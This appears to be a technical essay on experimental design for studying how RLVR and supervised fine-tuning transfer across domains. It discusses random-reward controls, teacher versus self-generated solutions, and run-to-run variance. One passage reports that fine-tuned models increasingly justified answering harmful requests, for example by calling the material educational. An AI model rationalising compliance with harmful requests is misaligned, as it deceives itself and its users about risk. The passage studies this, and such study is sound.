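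Shao and colleagues used the same setup to train eight more models, from the general-purpose Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families. Random and other uninformative rewards almost never helped the Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. The OLMo models improved substantially only with correct rewards. Smaller models also seemed less likely to benefit from random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained only 4.9 points on AMC, a set of problems from American school competitions, and only after about 100 training steps.

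### Why random rewards help some models

Shao and colleagues argue that clipping amplifies the model's existing habits, and that Qwen2.5-Math already has a useful one, writing Python code in its answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right in 60.9% of the answers where it wrote code (which was not run) and in 28.0% of the others. Starting its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points without any training. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98% of its answers, but was right 21% of the time when it did and 40% when it didn't, so amplifying that habit couldn't help.

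The increased use of code probably explains only part of the 21.4-point gain. If accuracy with and without code had stayed constant, raising the share of answers that use code from 65% to 95.6% would have added about 10 points, less than half of the gain. Less repetition may explain some of the rest. A reward for answers without obvious repetition also raised the scores of the Qwen2.5-Math models, though it did little for the other models.

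Shao and colleagues tested the role of clipping by removing it in three ways. Without clipping, random rewards brought no reliable gain on average. But two of the methods also cut the number of updates by a factor of eight, which by itself leaves less room for change. The third only switched clipping off, and its results varied so much that some runs still reached high scores.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that clipping causes the gains. They prove an upper limit on the clipping effect that shrinks as the training steps get smaller, and conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal under random rewards. A small limit isn't decisive on its own, because the unclipped part of the update averages zero and a small push in a constant direction can accumulate. They also find that clipping lowers entropy, meaning that the model spreads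 its probability over fewer possible answers, but that lower entropy doesn't by itself improve accuracy. Both groups therefore agree that clipping makes a model's answers less varied and that this alone isn't enough for a gain.

Chen and colleagues argue that the effect of random rewards depends on how strong the model is at the start. A more accurate model writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance, so random rewards damage it less. Chen and colleagues report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models as well as Qwen2.5-Math. They also cite Oertell and colleagues, who attribute such gains to quirks of the algorithm and the evaluation. In Oertell and colleagues' own runs, random rewards didn't consistently improve reasoning and sometimes harmed it.

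Wu and colleagues suspect a third explanation, contamination of MATH-500. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic instead, only correct rewards brought steady improvement. Shao and colleagues' AIME results partly fit this explanation. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points on the 2024 competition. On the 2025 competition, which is newer than the models, all rewards other than correct ones changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each competition has 30 questions, so a difference of 2 points means little. But contamination can't be the whole explanation, because Mao and colleagues saw gains from random rewards on synthetic problems.

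Mao and colleagues propose that the state of the learner matters as well as the quality of the answers it writes. They took two checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers. Both checkpoints then trained on both sets, with the same coin-toss rewards, for 500 updates in each of 16 runs. The last column below is calculated from the others by subtracting the best run.

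| Source of the answers | Model trained on them | Starting accuracy (%) | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy (%) | Mean gain of the other 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 | +0.2 |
| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | 13.5 | +4.5 | 80.0 | +0.4 |
| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5 | +2.9 | 14.0 | +2.3 |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5 | +13.7 | 57.0 | +11.7 |

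Within each set of answers, the two models were trained on the same text with the same rewards, so equally many wrong answers were rewarded by accident. The mid-training model still gained more. Its advantage is solid on its own answers, where the gains without the best runs are still 11.7 points against 2.3. On the other set, a single run that went from 13.5% to 80.0% supplied nearly all of the mean gain, and the remaining 15 runs hardly differ between the two models. The experiment is good evidence that accidental rewards aren't the complete explanation. It doesn't rule out every explanation based on model strength, because the mid-training model was also more accurate from the start. Both models also gained more from the mid-training model's answers, and Mao and colleagues accept that Chen's account may explain this.

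In a second experiment, they replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. In the best of 32 runs, the accuracy of a later OLMo-2 checkpoint rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they replaced the instruction with random tokens too, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% throughout. They saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. At least some of the effect of random rewards therefore needs only an instruction that prompts the right kind of behaviour.

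None of these experiments establishes why random rewards help, but that matters less for an experiment on transfer, because subtracting the random arm's score removes the effect of random rewards whatever its cause. Subtraction may not fully correct for memorised test items, though. Correct rewards favour correctly recalled answers over wrong ones and random rewards don't, so correct rewards may bring out more memorised answers and inflate the difference between the arms.

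Each starting model needs its own random-reward arm, because the name of a model family is a poor guide to whether the arm is necessary. Shao and colleagues found almost no benefit from random rewards for Llama and OLMo, while Chen and colleagues found gains in Llama and Mao and colleagues found them in OLMo-2. Mao and colleagues also found differences between stages of OLMo-2's single pretraining run: early on, even correct rewards do little; later, correct rewards work but random ones remain weak; and in mid-training, some random-reward runs reach high accuracy.

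### Scoring the arm outside the training domain

The random-reward gain on a mathematics test can't be used in place of the random-reward gain on a reading or coding test, because the habits that an uninformative update amplifies may help in one domain and not in another. Writing more Python helps Qwen2.5-Math-7B with mathematics, but would probably do nothing for questions about a passage of text, and might do harm. Less repetition could help on almost any test that limits output length. The experimenter can only find out which effect dominates by measuring it, and so has to run every out-of-domain task on both arms and subtract the random-reward arm's gain from the correct-reward arm's.

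The main studies of random rewards don't show how large the gain would be outside mathematics. Shao and colleagues scored their arms on MATH-500, AMC and AIME, which are all mathematics benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues relied mainly on MATH-500. Their results show that the control is necessary in mathematics, but it would be a mistake to use the 21.4 points as an estimate for another domain.

Some invented scores show how the estimate works. In every row, the starting model scores 50% in domain B.

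| Correct rewards (%) | Random rewards (%) | Difference (points) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 50 | 8 | The correctness signal accounts for the whole gain |
| 58 | 57 | 1 | Training without the signal does nearly as well |
| 58 | 42 | 16 | Half of the difference is damage from random rewards |
| 50 | 42 | 8 | Correct rewards prevented a loss but produced no gain |

The first and last rows have the same difference, and both meet the definition of transfer as an effect of the correctness signal, but only the first supports the claim that training on mathematics made the model better at B. The loss in the last row is plausible, because Clay and colleagues saw random rewards harm models when the training prompts were broad.

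Doing the same subtraction in the training domain helps interpret the second row. If correct rewards beat random ones by 15 points in mathematics and by 1 point in B, the model learned something from the reward signal but little of it transferred. If they beat random ones by only 1 point in mathematics too, there was little to transfer, and the result in B is not evidence against transfer. Both differences need intervals that account for variation between training runs, because the random arm varies at least as much as the correct-reward arm.

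### Other control rewards

Replacing correct rewards with coin tosses removes the information about correctness, but it also increases the number of problems that contribute to each update. With correct rewards, a problem that the model always gets right or always gets wrong contributes nothing. With fair coin tosses, all 16 answers to a problem earn the same reward only once in about 33,000 groups, so practically every problem contributes. If 40% of the problems have mixed results in the correct-reward arm, the random arm learns from two and a half times as many groups. Both arms make the same number of updates, but the model in the random arm has more opportunity to drift.

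Shuffling the true rewards within each group removes this difference. The checker marks the answers as usual, and the software then reassigns the same rewards at random. If two of eight answers were right, two randomly chosen answers get a 1, and the chance that they are the two right ones is 1 in 28. The advantages have the same sizes as before the shuffle, and problems with uniform results still produce no update. The expected unclipped update is again zero, because the shuffle treats all the answers in a group alike. However, the answer key now influences which problems the model trains on. A different checker would change the course of training, so the shuffled arm doesn't satisfy the strict condition that Mao and colleagues prove for coin tosses.

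A format-only reward gives a 1 to every answer that contains a non-empty box, regardless of its contents. Unlike coin tosses and shuffling, it keeps the incentive to write answers where the scoring program reads them. That incentive can account for most of the gain out of domain. In the four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models that Lyu examined, format accounted for 18.5 of the 22.5 points that RL added to multiple-choice scores on average. If random rewards don't change the answer format, subtracting a random arm's gain would still attribute those 18.5 points to the correctness signal. A format-only arm would show much of the same format gain, so subtracting its gain would remove that part from the estimate.

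In the 2025 version of their paper, Shao and colleagues report that format-only rewards raised MATH-500 scores by 13.8 points, well below the 21.4 points from random rewards, so the format-only arm isn't simply the random arm with something added. Interconnects puts the format-only gain at 19.8 points. The format reward also carries some information about correctness, because an answer that breaks off early has no box and usually no correct result.

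Inverting the rewards gives a 1 to every wrong answer and a 0 to every right one. Because GRPO standardises rewards within the group, every advantage keeps its size but changes sign, so a right answer that would have had +1.73 gets −1.73. Inverted rewards still carry all the information about correctness but train the model against it, which makes this arm a poor baseline. Subtracting its score from that of the correctly rewarded arm would add the harm of learning wrong answers to the benefit of learning right ones. Inversion also rewards answers that the checker can't read, which teaches bad formatting. This arm is most useful as a test of the setup, since if a model improves under inverted rewards, the improvement must come from something other than rewarding correct answers.

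In their incorrect-reward arm, Shao and colleagues had the model answer each training problem 64 times, kept only the problems on which the majority answer was wrong, and rewarded answers that matched it. The model gained 24.1 points. They suggest that many of these wrong labels were close to the truth, and that earning the reward still required a complete and readable answer. This arm differs from the correct-reward arm in both its rewards and its selection of problems, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards.

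| Control reward | What it holds fixed, besides problems and algorithm | What correct rewards minus this control measures |
|---|---|---|
| Independent coin tosses | Nothing further | All effects of the checker's verdicts, including format |
| True rewards shuffled within the group | Which problems produce updates, and the sizes of the advantages | The value of rewarding the right answers within a group, including format |
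| Format only | Pressure to put an answer where the program looks | The value of checking the answer itself |
| Inverted rewards | Sizes of the advantages, with the sign reversed | Benefit of right answers plus harm from wrong ones |

Experimenters can also flip only some of the rewards and see whether the gain changes with the share flipped. *Checking the Checkers* describes the strength of a noisy signal by J, the share of right answers that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect checker has J = 1, a coin toss 0 and an inverted checker −1. In an experiment by Lv that the survey summarises, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped (J = 0.2), against 75.9% without flips, but it stopped learning when 50% were flipped (J = 0). Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. A transfer study could plot the score in domain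 B against J, although the small drop at 40% flips suggests that the curve will be steep near zero and nearly flat elsewhere.

Shao and colleagues recommend that future studies include these uninformative rewards as a diagnostic control. If a study of transfer can include only one control arm, shuffled rewards may be the best choice, because they match the amount of training most closely and researchers can account for format afterwards by re-scoring the stored outputs. Coin tosses are better if the claim requires a control that has no access to the answer key.

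### What a gain under random rewards is worth

A model that improves under random rewards may really be better at the task. In the scores Shao and colleagues report, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 247 right answers out of 500 to 354 after training with random rewards. But this result undermines the explanation that rewarding correct mathematics taught the model to solve more problems. It doesn't show whether a better prompt would have produced the same answers without training.

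The random-reward arm can't show that reinforcement learning was necessary either. Both arms use it, so the difference between their results measures the effect of information about which answers are correct. A model could also get that information by imitating correct written solutions to the same problems.

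## The supervised fine-tuning arm on the same data

The SFT arm trains the same starting model to imitate written solutions to the problems used in the RLVR arm. It tests whether a gain in domain B came from reinforcement or would have come from any training on those problems. If both arms gain equally in B, reinforcement wasn't necessary. If the SFT arm gains less, reinforcement may have added something, but the written solutions may also have been poor or the SFT run may have been too short.

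### Where the claim that SFT memorises comes from

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and then changed the rules. In a card game, the model sees four cards and has to write an equation that uses each card once and equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt states the rule each time. In a navigation task, the model learns to give compass directions such as "northeast", and the test asks for turns such as "slightly left". Each task has a text version and an image version. The scores under the changed rules, in percent:

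| Task | Starting score | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

RL raised all four scores, while SFT lowered them all. A loss of spatial skill alone can't explain the drop from 80.8% to 1.3%. The model probably kept answering in compass directions whatever the prompt asked for, which would mean SFT trained it to ignore the stated rule. Chu and colleagues define memorisation as the ability to produce near-exact copies of training examples, so a low score under a new rule is only indirect evidence of it.

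The experiment also does not test transfer between domains, because the test task is the training task with one rule changed. The RL arm started from a model that had already gone through SFT, which Chu and colleagues found necessary to stabilise the output format, so the "After RL" column shows the effect of SFT followed by RL. The model also received the checker's feedback and could revise its answer over several turns, whereas in ordinary RLVR it only gets a reward.

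### What "same data" leaves open

The SFT and RLVR arms can share every problem and still learn from very different data. RLVR needs a problem and its final answer, and each verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit. SFT also needs a complete solution for the model to imitate token by token. That solution shows the next step at every point, which is information from its author that the RLVR arm never receives.

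Most studies take solutions from a stronger model, the teacher, and keep only those with the correct final answer. These solutions bring in the teacher's knowledge and its habits, such as checking a result or abandoning a failed approach. Reference solutions come with the dataset and are usually written by people. They add human knowledge, but they are often terse and their style may be very unlike the model's own.

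Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, held the problems fixed and varied the solutions. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems for eight epochs (passes through the data). One version used solutions from Qwen3-32B that included a long thinking passage. Another used the same solutions with the thinking passage deleted, and a third used human-written solutions of mixed quality. The changes from the starting model, in points:

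| Test | Teacher, with thinking | Teacher, thinking deleted | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | +17.3 | +4.6 | −3.0 |
| AIME 2024 | +51.3 | +2.3 | −0.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | +17.6 | +2.8 | −17.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | +19.2 | +4.2 | −5.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | +12.6 | +7.3 | −2.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | +4.7 | +7.5 | −11.4 |

The choice of solutions for SFT changed the coding score by almost 35 points. That is about twice RL's 17-point lead over the better of two SFT arms on the same test in Huan and colleagues' experiment, which used the same starting model. Researchers would conclude that SFT on mathematics damages coding if they used only the human-written solutions, and that it helps a lot if they used the thinking passages.

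The teacher arm is also a poor test of whether exposure to the problems causes transfer. Ren and colleagues trained the same model on the teacher's solutions to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The model's score rose by 27 points on AIME 2024 and by 8.9 on GPQA-Diamond, although the training set contained no mathematics beyond basic arithmetic. Much of what the model learned was evidently a way of working through problems. If a teacher arm matches RLVR out of domain, the match may therefore come from the teacher's way of working, and the problems themselves may have contributed little.

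Some of those habits are unwelcome. After SFT with thinking passages, 67.3% of the model's responses to harmful requests contained self-justification, such as the claim that the material was educational. The figure was 31.0% after SFT without them and 6.3% before training. Traces also differ in how useful they are for training, even when their final answers have been checked. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports that removing the traces that branched most often into new approaches improved generalisation after SFT.

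### Imitating the model's own correct solutions

The third source is the starting model. It generates several answers to each training problem, the RLVR checker grades them, and the model then trains on the correct ones. This arm comes closest to "same data" because it uses the same problems and answer key, with no solutions from another model or person.

It is also surprisingly close to RLVR. Let p be the model's chance of solving a problem, r the reward for an answer y, and π(y) the probability of that answer. The update that raises p fastest is

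$$\nabla p = \mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r-p)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

The first expression describes imitating correct answers, since wrong answers have r = 0 and drop out. The second subtracts the average reward, as GRPO does. The two are equal because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1, which makes the average of ∇log π(y) zero. So on the first update, averaged over many sampled answers, both methods push the model in the same direction on each problem.

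GRPO and the SFT arm differ in how much weight they give each problem. If p is the model's chance of solving a problem, GRPO multiplies the update by 1/√(p(1−p)), because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The SFT arm keeps a single correct solution per problem, which multiplies the update by 1/p. A problem with p = 0.25 gets a weight of 2.3 from GRPO and 4 from the SFT arm, while one with p = 0.9 gets 3.3 and 1.1. The SFT arm therefore concentrates more on hard problems, provided the model solved them at least once. With 16 attempts, a problem with p = 0.05 has a 56% chance of yielding a correct solution, so nearly half of such problems drop out of the SFT training set.

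The arms differ more after the first update, because the RLVR arm then trains on new answers from the improved model, including answers to problems it could not solve before, while the SFT arm still trains on the starting model's answers. A gap between the arms mostly measures the value of fresh answers, along with the effects of weighting and of penalising wrong answers in small groups.

### Huan and colleagues' controlled comparison

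Huan and colleagues chose the teacher option. They collected 47,000 mathematics problems, had Qwen3-32B solve them with and without a thinking passage, and kept the correct solutions. They then trained Qwen3-14B-Base on one set or the other for 1.5 epochs. The RL arm started from the same model and received only the final answers. It ran GRPO for 140 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 answers per problem.

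Both SFT arms got worse outside mathematics, while the RL arm did not. The thinking arm is the better comparison because its average mathematics score was 49.8%, close to the RL arm's 53.8%, whereas the non-thinking arm rose only from 27.7% to 32.3%. Despite similar progress in mathematics, the thinking arm got worse at coding and the RL arm improved.

Huan and colleagues also measured how much training changed each model's token probabilities. On IFEval prompts, the divergence from the starting model was 0.283 for the non-thinking arm and 0.019 for RL. They conclude that RL preserves general abilities because it changes the model less. Their measurements of internal representations fit this explanation less well. On non-reasoning tasks, the average shift was nearly the same for the thinking arm (38.2) and RL (36.9), yet the thinking arm lost 26.9 points on IFEval and RL gained 0.8.

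An example in the paper suggests another cause. When asked to write a resignation email, the thinking SFT model changed the ranking of 158 tokens, including many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively", while the RL model changed 14. The SFT model had apparently learned to deliberate before every task, and scoring programs can misread the resulting output. Its score on HaluEval, which tests for made-up content, fell to 2.3%. Guessing on the test's yes-or-no questions would score about 50%, so the model was probably failing to give readable answers.

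The results of Ren and colleagues support this suspicion. One epoch of SFT on 20,000 of their teacher solutions raised the same starting model's HaluEval score from 54.7% to 75.2% and lowered its IFEval score by 4.4 points. They deleted the thinking passage before scoring IFEval, while Huan and colleagues do not mention this step when describing their evaluation. The two studies also used different problems and training schedules, so scoring may not explain the whole discrepancy. Re-scoring Huan and colleagues' stored outputs without the thinking passages would show how much of the loss they reported is real.

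### How long to train, and what to match

Ren and colleagues first reproduced the weak transfer with one epoch of SFT, then extended the run to eight epochs and tested intermediate checkpoints. Scores in coding, science and instruction-following fell at first, then recovered and ended above the starting model's. Answers grew sharply longer early in training and then shortened, and the longest answers tended to coincide with the lowest scores. At early checkpoints, the models often explored the same kinds of dead end repeatedly.

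Several tests also showed the dip and recovery when the learning rate stayed constant, which suggests that the recovery wasn't just an artefact of smaller updates as the learning rate fell during training. But training longer isn't always better. With a doubled, constant learning rate and 16 epochs, scores eventually dropped on most tests, including mathematics.

A short SFT run can therefore end in the dip. Huan and colleagues' SFT arms made about 138 updates of 512 solutions each, while Ren and colleagues' full run made 640 updates of 256. Huan and colleagues chose 1.5 epochs to match the RL arm, whose 140 steps of 512 problems also come to about 1.5 passes through the 47,000 problems. But the RL arm generated and trained on about 1.15 million answers, while each SFT arm trained on about 70,000 solutions. The RL arm also made at least four updates per step, though at a learning rate 50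 times lower.

No single rule makes the arms equal in every respect:

- Matching examples gives each arm the same number of problems, but RLVR then sees many answers to each one. Repetition matters too. Ren and colleagues compared eight passes through 2,500 solutions with one pass through 20,000, using 640 updates in both cases. GPQA-Diamond ended at 59.9% and 46.8% respectively, from a start of 44.1%.
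- Matching tokens corrects for long solutions. But every token in an SFT solution contributes to the update, while an RLVR group in which all answers are right or all are wrong contributes nothing.
- Matching compute suits a developer who has to choose a method on a fixed budget. Chu and colleagues plotted their scores against training compute for this reason. The experimenter has to decide whether the teacher's work counts towards the budget, which can change the ranking.
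- Matching the in-domain score suits the question of transfer best, because it compares what each arm gained in B for the same progress in A. It requires saved checkpoints from both arms, chosen on mathematics problems outside the test.

Matching the in-domain score is also imperfect because two models can reach the same mathematics score in different ways, one by reasoning better and the other by formatting better. It is also impossible when the arms' scores never overlap. Plotting the score in B against the score in A for every checkpoint shows both the overlap and any dip, and the experimenter doesn't have to justify a single stopping point.

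Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same problems as their SFT arm, with the same starting model, batch size, answer length limit and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, three of them outside mathematics, and results on general abilities were mixed. This reverses Huan and colleagues' ranking on reasoning, but it doesn't establish that imitation works better than reinforcement, because only the SFT arm had a teacher, a 32-billion-parameter model. Ren and colleagues also note that they didn't match total compute and that GRPO is sensitive to reward design.

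Model size changes the outcome for both methods. With identical teacher solutions and training, Ren and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse on every test, and its answers stayed long. The results of RLVR also depended on model size for probability questions about causal graphs, which ask what an observation implies, what an intervention would do, or what would have happened otherwise. Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 3 to 32 billion parameters generalised better after RLVR than after SFT, both within a type of question and across types, but only for some combinations of model size and training question. RLVR helped when the model could already reason about such questions fairly well, by improving how it summed over unobserved variables and reducing errors in the intermediate probabilities. A comparison of RL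 and SFT at one model size and on one kind of problem is therefore weak evidence about how the methods compare in general.

### Reinforcement or on-policy text

In the ICML 2026 version of their paper, Huan and colleagues identify on-policy fine-tuning as the key mechanism behind transfer, whether the training is RL or supervised. If they are right, the RL arm did better because the model trained on its own text, and the reward mattered mainly for selecting which text to reinforce. Comparing GRPO with imitation of a teacher can't test this, because the two arms differ in both the source of the text and the training signal.

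Separating the effect of GRPO's objective from the effect of on-policy data requires an arm that is both supervised and on-policy. In the simplest version, each round has the current model write new answers, the checker select the correct ones, and the model train on them. If this arm transfers as well as GRPO, then penalties for wrong answers and GRPO's weighting of problems aren't essential for transfer. If it transfers better than an arm that trains on the starting model's solutions throughout, then training on newly generated solutions improves transfer.

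Another option is on-policy distillation, in which the model being trained writes an answer and a teacher supplies probabilities for each next token as the target. This keeps the text on-policy but brings the teacher's knowledge back in. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, the two models need compatible thinking patterns, and the teacher must offer capabilities that the student hasn't already met in training. A weak result from this arm might therefore be due to a badly matched teacher rather than poor transfer.

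Ren and colleagues' long runs show that transfer doesn't require on-policy text. Their teacher solutions were off-policy throughout, and the 14-billion-parameter model still ended above its starting scores in coding, science and instruction-following. On-policy text may still make transfer easier, or protect abilities that off-policy training temporarily damages.

### A worked case with stages in sequence

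*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* trained Qwen3-4B with SFT and then with RLVR. Both stages used only false mathematical statements, and the model had to find a counterexample to each. The scores below are percentages averaged over four training seeds, and the RL column is for the version that rewarded only the outcome.

| Test | Start | After SFT | After SFT and RL | Change in SFT stage | Change in RL stage |
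|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding counterexamples | 30 | 34 | 46 | +4 | +12 |
| MATH-500 | 13 | 55 | 65 | +42 | +10 |
| GSM8K | 83 | 82 | 88 | −1 | +6 |
| College mathematics (MMLU) | 34 | 54 | 72 | +20 | +18 |
| Recognising true theorems | 27 | 0 | 66 | −27 | +66 |

The model gained 52 points on MATH-500, 42 of them during SFT. According to the paper, SFT also taught the model the answer template, so most of the 42 points may come from learning the format, though the scores alone don't show the exact share. Length may also have contributed. The starting model ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict on 62% of the true theorems it had to judge, and a model that learns to finish sooner will score higher without reasoning better. Recovering the unfinished answers would require a higher token limit, since re-scoring would recover only the misplaced ones.

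GSM8K is a cleaner test because the starting model already formatted its answers correctly there. SFT made no measurable difference to the score, while the score after RL was 5 points above the starting model's. The paper concludes that RL produces transfer and SFT does not.

That conclusion needs arms in parallel, and these stages ran in sequence. The last column of the table measures

$$S(\text{SFT, then RL}) - S(\text{SFT})$$

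while a comparison of the two methods would measure

$$S(\text{RL}) - S(\text{SFT})$$

with both arms starting from the unmodified model. The two differences are equal only if RL reaches the same score with or without SFT beforehand. The RL stage also had more to work with. SFT used 1,000 statements and took under five minutes, while RL used 3,506 other statements and took about nine hours on the same graphics card. Continuing SFT on new statements for longer might have raised GSM8K too.

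"Same data" would have been ambiguous for that extra SFT arm. For 2,318 of the 3,506 RL statements, the researchers had a working checker but no confirmed counterexample. RLVR can train on such problems because it only needs to check answers, but SFT first needs a person or a model to solve them.

In the last row of the table, which looks like the strongest case against imitation, SFT on false statements alone made the model treat true theorems as false too, and RL on false statements repaired this. But the paper acknowledges that mixing true theorems into the training data would remove the effect. The repair also depended on the reward. With partial credit for counterexamples that met some of the conditions, recognition of true theorems recovered only to 33%, half the level reached with the outcome-only reward. The two RL versions shared their data and starting point, so the 33-point difference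 came from the reward formula alone.

### Which SFT arms a study needs

A study that attributes transfer to reinforcement learning needs at least two SFT arms. Both should start from the same model as the RLVR arm and use the same problems.

One SFT arm trains the starting model on its own correct solutions, selected by the RLVR checker. This adds no outside information, so if the arm matches the RLVR arm in domain B, the transfer can't be attributed to RLVR's repeated cycle of writing and reinforcing solutions. The other arm trains the starting model on a stronger model's correct solutions, including their reasoning. This shows what imitation can achieve when the solutions are good, so the RLVR arm has to beat it to support a claim that RL transfers better than SFT. Human-written solutions are acceptable for a third arm but a poor choice for the only SFT arm, which could then lose because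 of the solutions' quality.

Both arms should run until the mathematics score levels off, with tests in domain B at several checkpoints, so that a temporary dip isn't mistaken for the final result. Each arm also needs its own learning-rate search, with the same number of trials. If the RLVR run starts from a model that has already had SFT, the SFT arms should start from that model too. A claim that on-policy text is the cause requires one more arm, in which the model rewrites its own solutions in every round.

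If the budget allows only one SFT arm, the model's own solutions are the better training data for testing a claim about reinforcement, because the result of an arm trained on a teacher's solutions can depend on how strong the teacher is. Sampling 16 answers to each of Huan and colleagues' 47,000 problems would produce 752,000 answers, about two thirds as many as their RL run generated. The experimenter should also report how many problems produced no correct solution, and score the RLVR arm separately on test problems of similar difficulty, because the SFT arm had the fewest training examples at that level.

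## Replication across model families, training runs and test items

Control arms show what caused a gain in one experiment, but not whether the gain would appear again, because the result also depends on the model, chance variation in the training run, and the test questions. A study of one model family supports a claim about that family only. A study with one training seed per arm compares two particular trained models, and another pair trained the same way might show a smaller difference or the opposite one. If the test is short, even the scores of those two models are uncertain.

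### Why more questions can't replace a second run

Suppose an experimenter trains two arms with n runs each and gives every trained model the same m questions. The variance of the measured difference between the arms is roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{D}) \approx \frac{2\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}{m}$$

where σ_run is the standard deviation of the score between training runs of the same recipe, and σ_item is the standard deviation, across questions, of the difference between the arms. Adding questions shrinks only the second term.

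If σ_run is 2 points and σ_item is 36 points, about the value when the two arms disagree on 13% of the questions, then one run per arm on 1,000 questions gives a standard error of 3.0 points for the difference. Increasing the number of questions to 10,000 lowers the standard error to 2.9 points, whereas using five runs per arm on the original 1,000 questions lowers it to 1.7.

Pooling the answers from all runs can hide how few runs there were. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) compared ordinary GRPO with a variant for models that read images, using two training seeds. The variant was ahead by 1.0 point with one seed and 0.7 with the other. Pooling 21,342 records of individual questions gives a p-value of 0.00027 (the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference), which is good evidence that these particular checkpoints differ. But for a claim about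 the training method, there are only two observations, and a t-test on them gives a p-value of 0.11. The paper describes its two seeds as indicators of variance, not as distributions.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found how much scores can vary between training runs when they fine-tuned a Qwen model to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions. They estimated the error from the choice of questions at about ±3.4 points, less than half of the 7.7-point range between runs. They had already interpreted several smaller differences between training recipes, and the extra runs invalidated five of their written conclusions.

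These runs used SFT, so the numbers don't apply directly to RLVR. Formatting also contributed to the difference between runs. In the low run, 41% of the answers lacked the final line that the prompt asked for, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two.

### How precise a short test is

AIME has 30 problems, so one more right answer raises the score by 3.3 points. At 50% accuracy with one attempt per problem, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or 9.1 points, so a 95% interval extends about 18 points to either side.

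Extra attempts remove only part of this error. If the model solves problem i with probability pᵢ and makes k attempts at each of m problems, then

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{m}\left[\mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\mathrm{mean}\big(p_i(1-p_i)\big)}{k}\right]$$

The first term comes from the choice of problems and the second from randomness in sampling answers. Suppose a model solves half of the 30 problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Raising k, the number of answers sampled per problem, from 1 to 32 cuts the standard error only from 9.1 points to 7.4. If the claim concerns those 30 problems alone, the first term doesn't apply, and the same increase in k cuts the standard error from 5.5 points to 1.0. For a claim about competition mathematics in general, the standard error has to include both terms.

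*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured the variation due to sampling by evaluating nine models 20 times each with different seeds, without retraining them. It reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points for pass@1. The 15 is probably a range rather than a standard deviation, because the true standard deviation for independent attempts at 30 problems can't exceed 9.1 points, and none in the paper's table of standardised results exceeds 9.0.

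Changing the temperature also moved average scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p (which limits sampling to the most probable tokens) moved them by up to 8. Scores depended on hardware too, with one model's AIME 2024 score varying by up to 8 points across five computer clusters. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten evaluation seeds for small tests.

Later measurements agree on the size of the sampling noise. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) reports standard deviations of 6 to 8 points on AIME 2024 across four rounds of evaluation. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points with 32 attempts per problem. Multiplying by √32 gives 4 to 7 points for a single attempt.

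Repeating an evaluation with different seeds still tests only one trained model. In the standardised results of Hochlehnert and colleagues, DeepScaleR, a model trained with RL, averaged 37.0% on AIME 2024 over ten evaluation seeds, and its starting model averaged 28.7%. The sampling error of that 8.3-point difference is about 2.6 points, so the released model very probably does better than its starting model on these problems. Testing whether the same recipe would produce the gain again requires a second training run.

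### How much training runs differ

A training seed can control several sources of randomness. In *WinDOM* (2026), which trained a model to locate elements on a screen, the seed determined which 8,000 prompts were used for training, their order and the sampling of answers. In *DAGent* (2026), it determined the order of the data and the initial values of the trainable weights. A study should state what its seed changes, because replicates that all use the same subset of prompts can't show how much the results depend on the choice of subset.

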